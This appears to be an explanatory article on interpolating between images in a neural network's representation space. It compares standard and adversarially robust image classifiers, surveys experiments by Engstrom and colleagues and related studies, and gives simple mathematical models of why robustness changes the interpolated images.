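# Interpolating between images in a neural network's representation space

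## What an image between two others can reveal about a network

Interpolating in representation space is a method for studying how an image-recognition network organises pictures. Such a network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes a label such as "dog" or "race car" from that list. The method takes the lists for two pictures, picks a point between them, and searches for a picture that the network maps to that point. The result may look like a sensible intermediate, two photographs printed on top of each other, or static.

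Researchers use the interpolated image as evidence on whether a network sorts images by the features that people see. Much of their interest is in comparing standard models with robust models. Standard models are trained only to minimise errors on unaltered images, while robust models are also trained to keep their answers when someone changes the image slightly.

### Representations and the images that share them

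*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom et al., 2019) defines the representation R(x) of an image x as the activations (output values) of the network's penultimate layer, the one before the classifier. Other studies choose an earlier layer. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reduces them to 2,048. The classifier then computes one weighted sum of those 2,048 numbers for each label, and the label with the highest sum is the network's prediction.

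The distance in representation space between two images is the ordinary straight-line distance between their vectors:

$$\|R(x_1) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

If the distance between two images in representation space is zero, the classifier gives them identical scores, whatever they look like. Many pairs of images are at or very near distance zero. A continuous map from 150,528 dimensions to 2,048 must be many-to-one, meaning that it sends some different inputs to the same output. Some of this loss is useful, since a dog in shade and the same dog in sunlight should have similar representations. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) demonstrated the loss by taking the 1,000 numbers that an early network had computed for a single picture and reconstructing from them five different images that were practically equivalent to the network.

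Losing information becomes a problem when it removes differences that matter to people. Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015) give a simple example in *Geodesics of Learned Representations*. One can describe an image as a sum of wave patterns, keeping the strength of each wave and discarding its position. This description usefully stays the same when the whole picture slides sideways, but it also stays the same when every wave moves by a different amount, which ruins the picture. Trained networks have a similar weakness. Engstrom and colleagues easily constructed pairs of images that look completely different but have nearly the same representation in a standard model. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes this weakness as too little sensitivity to meaningful changes, and discusses it alongside the better-known problem of too much sensitivity to meaningless ones.

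*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that the images a standard ResNet-50 confidently assigns to one class vary along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, whereas natural photographs of a class vary along roughly 20. These figures do not apply directly to images that share a representation, which is a stricter condition than sharing a label, but they give a sense of how many images a network assigns to a class that no person would recognise.

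### Blending a dog and a cat

Suppose x₁ is a photograph of a dog and x₂ a photograph of a cat. The simplest image between them is the pixel blend, λx₁ + (1−λ)x₂, where λ runs from 0 (all cat) to 1 (all dog). At λ = 0.5, each pixel is the average of the two pixels at its position. If the dog's nose has a brightness of 30 and the same spot in the cat photograph is a pale wall with a brightness of 210, the blend has a grey patch there with a brightness of 120.

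The nose has faded and the wall shows through it, but the nose has kept its shape and position. The same thing happens all over the picture, so the viewer sees a faint dog and a faint cat in the same place, an effect known as ghosting. An illustrator drawing an animal halfway between the two would shorten the muzzle and sharpen the ears, and both changes move edges. Averaging pixel by pixel only makes one edge fainter and another stronger, without moving either.

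### The probe

The probe does its averaging on the representations instead. Engstrom and colleagues write it as a search for the image

$$x_\lambda = \arg\min_x \left\| \big(\lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda) R(x_2)\big) - R(x) \right\|_2$$

The expression in the inner brackets is the interpolated representation, a point on the straight line between R(x₁) and R(x₂). The search starts from a seed image, which may be random noise, one of the photographs or their pixel blend. The computer calculates the seed's representation and its distance from the interpolated representation, works out how making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would change that distance, and adjusts all the pixels to reduce it. After many rounds, the distance stops shrinking, and the resulting image is the representation blend. Repeating the search for a series of values of λ gives a sequence of images that runs from cat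 to dog.

Representation inversion means finding an image that fits a given representation. It has no single answer because the network can map many images to the same representation. *Readout Representation* (2025) therefore defines the solution as the set of all inputs that minimise the mismatch. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) also notes that matching a target generally picks out a class of equivalent inputs. The seed can affect which of these inputs the search finds.

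How realistic the image looks can also depend on factors outside the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi added a penalty on large differences between neighbouring pixels, which steers the search towards smoother and more photographic results. This penalty is a natural-image prior, a term for anything in the procedure that favours realistic images whatever the network encodes. A prior improves the pictures but makes it hard to tell whether their realism came from the network or from the prior, so Engstrom and colleagues did not use one.

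The target may also not correspond to any image. Hénaff and Simoncelli point out that the vectors a network can produce form an irregular set, so the straight line between two of them may pass outside it. The search then finds only the closest available match. Their method instead looks for the shortest path the network can produce, considering the path as a whole, and they call this path a representational geodesic.

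An image halfway between two others can expose a representation that keeps too much information as well as one that discards too much. Hénaff and Simoncelli argue that inverting the representation of a single image, though simpler, exposes only the second fault. For example, a representation that merely copies the pixels, R(x) = x, passes the inversion test perfectly because inverting it returns the original photograph, even though it has organised nothing. But its image halfway between a dog and a cat is just a blend of the pixels, with faint traces of both animals.

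### What success and failure would mean

The probe is motivated by the hope that, in a good representation, the distance between two images matches how different they look, and moving in a given direction changes something a person could name. If some direction corresponded to muzzle length, for example, inverting the point halfway between two animals would produce an image of a single animal with a medium-length muzzle.

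Pixels don't have the first property. In *Image Quality Assessment*, Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) distorted a photograph of a boat in five ways, all with the same average squared pixel error. One version is only a little brighter or darker than the original, while others are visibly blurred or speckled with noise.

Distances between a trained network's activations match human judgments of image similarity better than pixel distances do. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) showed people a small image patch with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. Averaged over six test sets, pixel distance matched people's answers 63.2% of the time, while activation distances from three classification networks matched them 67.0 to 68.9% of the time. The highest possible score was 73.9%, because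 people's answers were inconsistent. Untrained networks did much worse than trained ones, so the advantage comes from learning.

That supports part of the hope. Zhang and colleagues also found that features better suited to classification tended to match human judgements better, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work in which features that classify better can match human judgements less well. Comparing a patch with its distorted copies also provides little evidence about the long stretch between a dog and a cat, where the probe operates.

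The probe can fail in several ways. Ghosting suggests that the representation has kept the two pictures as separate overlays. If the result still looks like the seed, the search reached its target through changes too small or too strange for a person to notice. When the seed is a pixel blend, these two failures look the same, and only a different seed can tell them apart. Sometimes the search ends in noise. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that images matched to the late layers of a single network remain unrecognisable. Finally, the sequence may show a cat for most of its length and then jump to a dog. Every frame could look fine, but equal steps in the representation would not look equal to a viewer.

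### Adversarial examples

The strongest reason to doubt the hope came from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would alter the label. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a change that people could hardly see. In one set of altered photographs, the network labelled every image "ostrich". They called such images adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained that a network sums many weighted inputs, so if each input shifts slightly in the direction its weight favours, the shifts add up to a large change in the total. They also concluded that two images no person can tell apart may belong to completely different classes inside the network, so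 distance there cannot be a faithful measure of perceived difference. When the probe searches through a standard model, it may therefore hit its target by adding an invisible pattern to the seed.

### Adversarial training and the size limit ε

Adversarial training is the main remedy. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, θ, to make its average error on the training images small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, asked for a small average error after an adversary has done its worst to each image:

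$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the change the adversary makes, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is an attack that starts near the original image and takes several steps that each raise the loss, moving the image back whenever it leaves the permitted range. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images.

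Training on random changes protects a network much less than training on the attack itself. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with a simpler, one-step attack. An ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images. A network trained with random noise of the same size misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on attacked images misclassified 17.9%.

The size limit ε restricts how much the adversary may change an image, and its meaning depends on how that change is measured. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε caps the change to any single pixel value. A common setting is 4/255, or four brightness levels out of 255. Under the ℓ2 norm, which Engstrom and colleagues use, ε caps the length of the whole change, treated as one vector. Their limit of 3.0, for pixel values between 0 and 1, comes to only about two brightness levels per value when spread evenly over 150,528 values.

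Making a network robust within such limits reduces its accuracy on ordinary images, and the robustness remains incomplete. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, list a strong current robust model that labels 79.7% of ordinary ImageNet test photographs correctly and 62.3% under attack at ε = 4/255. Salvatore and colleagues add that accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound, since someone may find a better attack.

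Engstrom and colleagues see adversarial training as more than a defence. If people ignore the permitted changes, a network that learns to ignore them too is somewhat closer to human vision, and its representation may improve as a result. But the formula covers only small neighbourhoods of the training images, not the region between a dog and a cat, so experiments are needed to show whether the benefit extends that far.

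Reznik and colleagues give a reason for caution. They generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust models disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four models involved matched people's choices about half the time, but the average had to be 50% because each choice could match only one of the two models. A fairer test used 17 other robust models that had no part in making the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

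### How studies judge an in-between image

All these experiments test for perceptual coherence, which means that each intermediate image should look like one plausible scene and the sequence should change gradually. There is no agreed formal definition of perceptual coherence. Even similarity is hard to define formally, because it depends on what the viewer attends to. For example, Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and there is no right answer.

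Many studies just print the images and describe them. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, compares sequences by looking for smooth transitions and for blends and artifacts partway along the path. Readers can check these judgments, but only for the printed examples.

Others use automatic scores, most often SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM, the structural similarity index of Wang and colleagues, slides a small window over two images and compares their brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark at each position. The average over all positions reaches its maximum of 1 only if the images are identical. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained network and adds up the differences between their activations at several layers. Zhang and colleagues fitted the weights in this sum to human judgements. A lower LPIPS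 score means the images are more alike.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, SSIM agreed with people 63.1% of the time, no better than plain pixel distance. Their collection of about 484,000 judgements is still used to evaluate new models, as in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). LPIPS is also awkward to use here because it relies on the activations of a standard network, and how well such representations match perception is in question.

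Both scores also compare one image with another, and a dog and a cat have no correct midpoint to use as the reference. Scoring neighbouring frames against each other can still show whether the sequence changes gradually. But a series of pixel blends changes very gradually, even though every frame in the middle shows the two images superimposed.

The remaining option is to ask people, which is slower, and the results depend heavily on the question. Someone asked which of two images is closer to a third can judge by colour or by shape. To avoid this ambiguity, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which two patches appeared for one second each and the viewer said only whether they were the same. That question has a right answer, but it measures whether people notice a difference, and an image can clearly differ from both of its neighbours and still be a good picture of an animal.

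## Images found by optimising pixels directly

The simplest way to run the probe is to adjust pixels until the representation fits the target, without adding anything that favours realistic pictures. Everything in the result must then come from the seed or the network. Engstrom and colleagues did this in 2019 with standard and robust networks. On their main dataset, the two networks had the same architecture and training schedule, and differed only in whether an attacker altered the training images.

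### The networks and their accuracy

Both networks were ResNet-50s, and the representation came from the penultimate layer. The main dataset was Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, which is a large collection of labelled photographs. It groups 203 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The groups are very uneven in size, with 118 of the original classes in "dog" and three in "frog". Engstrom and colleagues chose this smaller problem because adversarial training on all of ImageNet was difficult and computationally demanding, though they also trained one robust network on the full set.

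To train the robust networks, they attacked each image in seven steps of length 0.5, starting from a random point and staying within the ℓ2 limit of 3. They then measured robustness with a longer attack of 20 steps. An attack of 100 steps changed the accuracy only marginally. Their 2019 test results were:

| Network | Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack (ℓ2, ε = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
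| Standard ResNet-50 | Restricted ImageNet | 98.01% | 4.74% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Restricted ImageNet | 92.39% | 81.91% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 76.13% | 0.13% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.90% | 35.16% |

Under attack, the standard network did worse than random guessing among the nine labels, which would be right 11% of the time. The robust networks were less accurate on ordinary images, by less than six percentage points on the nine pooled classes and about 18 on the full ImageNet.

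Robust classifiers have improved a good deal since then. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with standard models. The most robust ImageNet model on the leaderboard correctly labels 78.80% of unaltered photographs and 62.12% under attack. The best standard model correctly labels 91.0% of unaltered photographs. Progress on the leaderboard may have slowed, since its newest entry dates from 2024.

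The 62.12% is not comparable with the 35.16% in the table, because the leaderboard limits the change to each pixel value to 4/255, while Engstrom and colleagues limited the ℓ2 length of the whole change to 3. Their limit allows an attacker to turn three pixels from black to white if nothing else changes, which the leaderboard's limit forbids. But changing every value by 4/255, which the leaderboard allows, gives an ℓ2 length of about 6, twice their limit. The 62.12% may also be slightly too high. The model uses a method called MeanSparse, and RobustBench notes that a MeanSparse model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, fell from 75.28% under the usual attack to 73.10% under one adapted to the method.

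Part of the improvement came with larger and newer architectures. Reznik and colleagues list a robust ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, at 71.0% accuracy on unaltered images and 42.2% under attack. This is well below the best models of other designs, although the ResNet-101 also had a shorter training schedule. The 2019 pictures therefore come from a network far less accurate than those available now. Accuracy figures don't show whether a more accurate robust network also gives better blends.

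### From matching one image to matching a blend

Engstrom and colleagues began with representation inversion. They took a source image x₁ as the seed and a target image x₂, and looked for the image whose representation lies closest to the target's:

$$x' = \arg\min_{x} \| R(x) - R(x_2) \|_2, \quad \text{starting from } x = x_1$$

At each step, the search uses the gradient to move all the pixel values in the direction that reduces the distance fastest. It takes 10,000 steps, each of size 1. The settings cap the total change at a length of 1,000, but this has no effect because two images of this size with values between 0 and 1 can be at most about 388 apart.

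Interpolation uses the same search but replaces R(x₂) with the interpolated representation λR(x₁) + (1−λ)R(x₂). For a sequence of T + 1 frames, λ takes the values 0, 1/T, 2/T and so on up to 1. A separate search produces each frame without using the others, so any similarity between neighbouring frames must come from the network or the seeds.

### What inversion returned

With the robust network, the search turned a randomly chosen seed photograph into an image that resembled the target in its main features, though not in every detail. Different seeds led to similar results. With the standard network, the image usually still looked like the seed, even though its representation had become nearly identical to the target's. Engstrom and colleagues found the same contrast on the full ImageNet. When they started from Gaussian noise instead of a photograph, the robust network's images again resembled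 their targets, but the standard network's images showed nothing meaningful.

The effect of adversarial training extends well beyond the small neighbourhoods that its formula covers. A robust network has learned to ignore changes up to length 3, so a search has to go further than that. To check whether this explains the difference between the networks, Engstrom and colleagues repeated the inversion while limiting how far the image could move from its seed. They plotted the smallest remaining distance to the target's representation, as a fraction of that representation's length, against this limit. In the standard network, the search came close to the target without moving far from the seed. In the robust network, the remaining distance stayed large until the limit was much greater than 3.

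The graph alone shows only that a robust network requires large pixel changes, which could still be meaningless. Pictures from the same test give some evidence that the changes are meaningful. Features of the target had begun to appear in the source image even under tight limits, where the search fell well short of its target.

Inversion also worked on kinds of images that were absent from the robust network's training data. Engstrom and colleagues started from noise and inverted photographs from ImageNet classes outside the nine pools, as well as artificial patterns. The reconstructions consistently resembled the originals, which suggests that the network's 2,048 numbers keep more than the information needed to tell nine kinds of animal apart. This matters for interpolation because an animal halfway between a dog and a bird is also unlike any training photograph.

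Good inversion doesn't guarantee good interpolation, however. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of i-RevNet, a network that loses no information, so an image can be recovered exactly from its representation. Interpolating between these representations still doesn't produce sensible intermediate images, which suggests that a network can keep all the information in an image but organise it badly.

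### What interpolation returned

Engstrom and colleagues interpolated between random pairs of images from the Restricted ImageNet test set and printed the robust network's sequences beside the corresponding pixel blends. The robust network's frames lack the ghosting seen in the pixel blends, and they describe these frames as perceptually plausible. The standard network's frames look much like pixel blends.

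That last result is less informative than it seems, because the search started from the pixel blend. The ghosting could mean that the standard representation stores the two pictures as overlays, or that the search changed almost nothing visible. The inversions from noise support the second explanation. If the ghosts came from the representation, a search starting from noise should at least recover a recognisable picture when its target is a single photograph, and in the standard network it didn't. The limited-distance test also supports the second explanation, since it showed that very small changes to an image are enough to make its representation in a standard network match the target. So the standard network's sequences probably reflect the starting image more than how the network arranges dogs and cats.

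The seed also matters for interpreting the robust network's success. The caption that names the pixel blend as the seed belongs to the standard network's figure, but both networks share one set of search settings, so the robust searches probably started from the blend too. If so, the result is in one way more impressive, because the search turned two overlaid photographs into a single scene with only the network pushing it towards one. But the seed also supplied a layout, colours and two animals in roughly the right places, and because pixel blends change gradually with λ, the seeds may have contributed to the smoothness of the sequence. The two end frames would test nothing, because at λ = 0 and λ = 1 the seed is already one of the photographs and fits its target perfectly.

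Starting the interpolation from noise, or from several unrelated photographs, would separate these influences. Engstrom and colleagues varied the starting image in this way for inversion but show no such comparison for interpolation. Inversion from noise worked with the robust network when the target was a single photograph, so interpolation might well work from other starting images too. But a point between two photographs is a harder target, because there may be no image with exactly that representation.

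Engstrom and colleagues judged the sequences by eye and did not count how many pairs failed. They also did not report how close each blended image came to its target representation, so a frame that looks wrong might reflect a poor representation or an unfinished optimisation. They chose the pairs at random, which gives some protection against cherry-picking. They repeated the inversions on the full ImageNet but showed interpolations only for the nine-class version, where the robust network was far more accurate.

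### Changing one feature at a time

Engstrom and colleagues also tested whether individual numbers in the representation correspond to something a person could name. They picked one of the 2,048 numbers and adjusted an image for 200 steps to make that number as large as possible. In the robust network, maximising the same number produced the same kind of pattern whether they started from a photograph or from noise. The test photographs with the highest values for that number also contained the pattern. In the standard network, the resulting images usually looked like the starting image or contained abstract patterns that were hard to make out.

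The researchers could add a feature to a photograph and keep the rest intact by stopping the optimisation early, once the chosen number in the representation exceeded all the others. By then, the animals in the pictures had acquired stripes or red limbs. If many of the numbers correspond to features in this way, that helps explain why averaging two representations gives one animal with intermediate features. But researchers chose the names "stripes" and "red limbs" by looking at the pictures, and a pattern that persists across seeds may still have no good name.

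Optimising pixels doesn't always produce a recognisable picture, even with robust networks. Reznik and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte worked with handwritten digits and small photographs. They optimised pixels so that two networks would confidently give different labels to the same image. When both networks were robust, people often could not recognise anything in the result. There may be no ordinary photograph that meets this requirement, whereas an interpolated target lies between the representations of two real photographs. Neither experiment measured how far a target can be from real photographs before a robust network stops producing recognisable images.

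### Sequences made from large adversarial changes

Several of the same researchers had already produced smooth sequences between classes with a different method. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) searched for the change to a test photograph that would most increase the network's error. This is an ordinary adversarial attack, except that they allowed a much larger change than in training. On Restricted ImageNet, they trained the network with an ℓ2 limit of 1 and attacked it with a limit of 40. A change of length 40 spread evenly over the image shifts each colour value by about 26 out of 255, which is easy to see.

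The attack on the standard network produced what looked like a noisy copy of the original, while attacks on the robust networks produced images that people could often take for members of another class. Tsipras and colleagues then drew a straight line in pixel space from the original to the altered image and showed the images along it, which changed smoothly and plausibly from one class to another.

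These frames are pixel blends, but they avoid ghosting, probably because the attack reworked the original photograph in place. The first and last images share a background and many outlines, so little shows through when they are blended. The network influenced only the last image, and the frames in between are weighted averages of the two. The sequence shows that a robust network's errors lead towards recognisable members of other classes. It doesn't show what the network maps to the middle of the line between two given photographs, because the researchers supplied only one photograph and the attack found the other end.

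Tsipras and colleagues also displayed the gradients as pictures of which pixels most affect the network's error. These pictures followed edges and other visible features of the object in robust networks, but looked like noise in standard ones. The searches of Engstrom and colleagues also follow gradients, though of a distance rather than an error. A similar difference at each step could therefore build up over 10,000 steps into a new animal in a robust network or an invisible pattern in a standard one.

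The smooth sequences reminded Tsipras and colleagues of those from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to produce images while another learns to tell them from photographs. Adversarial training also combines a minimisation with a maximisation, and they conjectured that this shared structure explains the resemblance, but left it to others to test.

### A repetition with cheaper training

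Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, repeated the interpolation test while studying how to speed up adversarial training. The attack is the slow part, because each of its seven steps requires another gradient. Their faster version starts from a random change within the limit, takes a single step of 1.5 times ε, and shrinks the change back to the limit if it exceeds it.

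On two graphics processors, 150 passes through Restricted ImageNet took 17.7 hours with standard training and 39.8 hours with the one-step attack. Goodwin and colleagues estimated that the seven-step attack would take 127.5 hours. The one-step network was more accurate than the seven-step network under weak attacks and less accurate under strong ones.

They then interpolated between pairs of photographs in all three networks, showing three intermediate frames for each pair. Both robust networks gave smoother transitions than the standard one. Other pictures suggested that training with less computation had slight drawbacks. The patterns that individual numbers responded to were slightly less complex, and large adversarial changes produced slightly less distinct animals. Coherent blends evidently don't require the full seven-step attack during training, though the attack's strength may affect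 how much detail they contain.

Goodwin and colleagues' result is only partly an independent confirmation of Engstrom and colleagues' result. For Restricted ImageNet, they used the seven-step network that Engstrom and colleagues had already trained, so the one-step network is the new evidence. The architecture, dataset and software package were also the same. Goodwin and colleagues say that they sampled their examples at random and saw the same behaviour consistently across many others, but they too judged the images by eye and gave no counts. Their printed formula subtracts the second representation where Engstrom and colleagues add it, but this is probably a misprint, since Goodwin and colleagues describe the procedure as linear interpolation.

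### Nearly blank images in current encoders

All of these interpolation experiments used ResNet-50 classifiers. Much of computer vision now relies on general-purpose encoders, networks whose representations serve many tasks, such as searching a collection of photographs. Examples include CLIP, which learns from captioned images and represents images and text as vectors in the same space, and DINOv3, which learns from images alone. An experiment from October 2026 suggests that these encoders still have the weakness that Engstrom and colleagues found in standard classifiers.

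In *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) began with a plain white image and a target vector. Their program picked one colour value of one pixel at random, replaced it with a random value, and kept the change only if it increased the cosine similarity between the image's representation and the target. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The program made 50,000 attempts per target and never used a gradient.

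For CLIP, the targets were captions of the form "a photo of a ..." for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For DINOv3, each target was the average representation of 50 photographs of a class. The finished images were white with scattered specks. On average, the program had changed roughly 440 of the 150,528 values (0.29%) for CLIP and 920 (0.61%) for DINOv3.

| Encoder | Mean similarity of real photographs to the target | Mean similarity of nearly blank images | Nearly blank images closest to their own target among 1,000 |
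|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.267 | 0.331 | 94.1% |
| DINOv3 | 0.580 | 0.537 | 85.8% |

In CLIP, the nearly blank images matched the caption better on average than real photographs of the class did. In DINOv3, they scored slightly below the photographs on the mean and slightly above them on the median. When the program changed the same number of values at random, the images matched their own target only 0.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance. Gupta and colleagues also added the 1,000 CLIP images to a collection of 1.28 million real photographs and searched it with the class captions. For 32.1% of the captions, the first result was the nearly blank image made for that class.

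The starting image mattered even more here than in the interpolation experiments. For CLIP, the success rate fell from 94.1% with a white starting image to 35.3% with a black one and 0.1% with random noise. For DINOv3, it fell from 85.8% with white to 69.4% with black and 0.1% with noise. Some noisy images may still fit the target, even though the search from noise almost always failed. A program that changes one value at a time has little effect on an image already full of random variation, while a gradient search can change every pixel at once.

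Gupta and colleagues also mixed each nearly blank image with a real photograph of the same class, at 100 blend levels. The similarity to the target often dropped sharply as the photograph faded in, and recovered only as the photograph came to dominate the blend. So two images can both score highly against a target even when the pixel blends between them don't. In an encoder like this, a search for an image that fits a given vector may have solutions that are nothing like one another, and which one it reaches can depend on the seed.

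The interpolation probe differs in that it aims at a point between two individual images, and CLIP was harder to fool when the target came from images instead of captions. The success rate fell to 27.8% on ImageNet and to 41.2% on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. Mean similarity in those tests was 0.62 and 0.53, so the nearly blank images were closer to their targets than to most alternatives, but their representations were far from an exact match.

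The optimised images were also specific to one encoder and fragile. DINOv3 matched images made for CLIP to the right target only 0.6% of the time, and even a CLIP model that divides images into larger patches did so only 1.1% of the time. In a test on 64 targets, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate from 93.8% to 14.1% for CLIP and from 82.8% to zero for DINOv3. Compressing or cropping the image during the search might therefore exclude such images, but it would add a natural-image prior.

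Even with these limits, the result makes it risky to treat high similarity in an ordinary encoder as evidence of similar content. If someone optimised an image's pixels directly to match an interpolated midpoint in CLIP or DINOv3, a close match would not show that the encoder represents a sensible intermediate scene. The image would more likely still look like its seed. This is an inference from a related experiment, since Gupta and colleagues mixed pixels and did not try to construct images from interpolated representations.

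They didn't test adversarially trained encoders either. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses publicly available ones, trained in the style of CLIP on images and text from the web. Running both the nearly blank search and the interpolation search on these encoders would show whether the contrast from 2019 also holds in much larger networks. Robustness still lowers accuracy on unaltered images in this setting. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, compares ways of making CLIP robust by how accurately the resulting models classify images without task-specific training. It reports 49 to 56% accuracy on unaltered images for earlier methods and 64 to 67% for its own.

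## Mathematical reasons why adversarial training changes the result

Simple algebra explains why the search for an in-between image changes the image much more with a robust network than with a standard one. It is harder to explain why those changes look meaningful, and researchers have proved only parts of their proposed explanations.

### An image made of two numbers

Suppose an image consists of just two numbers, (p, n). People can see p but not n. The representation is a single number, r. A standard network computes r = p + 10n, so it reacts ten times as strongly to n as to p. A robust network computes r = p + 0.1n.

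Let the two photographs be (0, 0) and (10, 0). Both networks map them to r = 0 and r = 10, so the target halfway between them is r = 5. A person would expect the in-between image to have p = 5.

Gradient descent changes each number in proportion to its effect on r. In the standard network it therefore changes n ten times as much as p, and from (0, 0) it reaches the target at about (0.05, 0.50). The visible number has hardly moved. In the robust network it changes p ten times as much as n, and ends at about (4.95, 0.50). Other seeds give other results:

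| Seed | Result in the standard network | Result in the robust network |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0.05, 0.50) | (4.95, 0.50) |
| (10, 0) | (9.95, −0.50) | (5.05, −0.50) |
| (5, 0), the pixel blend | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |

All six results fit the target. In the standard network the visible number stays close to the seed, while in the robust network it ends near 5 whatever the seed. The pixel blend already fits the target in both networks, so a search that starts there stays there.

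### Sensitivity and the cost of changing a representation

In a real network, the Jacobian J(x) plays the part of the weights 1 and 10. It is a table with a row for each number in the representation and a column for each pixel value, and each entry gives the rate at which that number changes with that pixel. For a small change δ, R(x + δ) is approximately R(x) + J(x)δ. The largest singular value of J is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a small change. If that factor never exceeds L on the straight line from a seed x to a final image x′, then

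$$\|R(x') - R(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|x' - x\|_2, \quad\text{so}\quad \|x' - x\|_2 \ge \frac{\|R(x') - R(x)\|_2}{L}$$

A smaller L therefore means that a given change in the representation requires a larger change in the pixels. In the example, L is about 10.05 for the standard network and 1.005 for the robust one. To change r by 5, the image has to move at least 0.50 for the standard network and 4.98 for the robust one, and gradient descent from either photograph moves it exactly that far. The same inequality explains how the robust network behaved when Engstrom and colleagues limited how far an image could move from its seed.

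L should be judged relative to the distances between the representations of different photographs. Dividing every number in the representations by 100 makes L a hundred times smaller, but it also makes those distances a hundred times smaller, so nothing has improved.

Terzi, Achille and colleagues, in *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability*, connect adversarial training to this quantity. They treat the representation as slightly noisy and ask how far its distribution shifts when someone changes the image by a small vector of length ε. The worst possible shift is approximately

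$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\lambda_1$$

where λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of a sensitivity matrix. If the noise is equally strong in every number of the representation, λ₁ is proportional to the square of the Jacobian's largest singular value. For a random change of the same length, the average of all the eigenvalues replaces the largest. In a network that reacts to only one direction among 150,528, that average is 150,528 times smaller than λ₁, so random noise almost never exposes the weakness. This fits the earlier result on handwritten digits, where training on noise gave almost no protection against attack.

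The derivation doesn't prove that a robust network has a small L everywhere the search goes. The approximation holds for small changes, and adversarial training applies them only around training images. Adversarial training also stabilises the labels directly and the representation only indirectly. The nine-label network of Engstrom and colleagues computes nine weighted sums from 2,048 numbers, so the representation can change in at least 2,039 independent directions without affecting any sum. The training objective doesn't directly penalise sensitivity in those directions, so the robust network's good behaviour there is an experimental finding.

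Terzi and colleagues even suggest that a network can become robust without a smaller Jacobian. In their formula, sensitivity depends on both the Jacobian and how much information the weights hold about the training data. In a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10, the amount of information fell as ε grew, but that doesn't show that the Jacobian stayed the same.

### Why low sensitivity is not enough

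Both networks in the example are linear, meaning that they only multiply and add. For any linear R,

$$R\big(\lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)x_2\big) = \lambda R(x_1) + (1-\lambda) R(x_2)$$

If the representation is linear, the representation of the pixel blend equals the interpolated representation, so the pixel blend always fits the target exactly. Gradient descent from a seed x₀ ends at x₀ + P(b − x₀), where b is the pixel blend and P keeps only the part of an image to which the representation responds. Whatever the seed, the result therefore combines the part of the blend that the representation responds to with the part of the seed that it ignores. Even a very robust linear representation doesn't favour an image of a single animal over a double exposure.

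A coherent blend therefore requires nonlinearity. Networks have many nonlinear steps because they set negative values to zero between layers, and some also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch.

Another example shows how a nonlinear representation can rule out the pixel blend. Suppose a strip of pixels has a bright dot at position 2 in one image and at position 8 in the other. Their pixel blend has two half-bright dots. If the representation consists of the light's average position and its variance, the two images are represented as (2, 0) and (8, 0), and the midpoint is (5, 0). The pixel blend has the right average position but a variance of 9, so it doesn't match the midpoint. Only a single dot at position 5 does. This works because the average changes gradually as the dot moves, while the variance rises above zero when the light is in two places. If the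 representation consisted of the brightness at each position, the midpoint would again be two half-bright dots.

Not every nonlinear representation removes the ghosts seen in a pixel blend. Squaring each pixel value, for example, is nonlinear, but interpolating between the squared values only makes the ghosts a little brighter. Where one image has a dark nose of brightness 30 and the other a pale wall of 210, the midpoint is a grey of 150, compared with 120 in the pixel blend.

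A representation can have low sensitivity and perfect inversion and still produce in-between images that are pixel blends. The representation R(x) = x, which copies the pixels, is an example. Its sensitivity is 1 in every direction, so any change in the representation requires an equally large change in the pixels.

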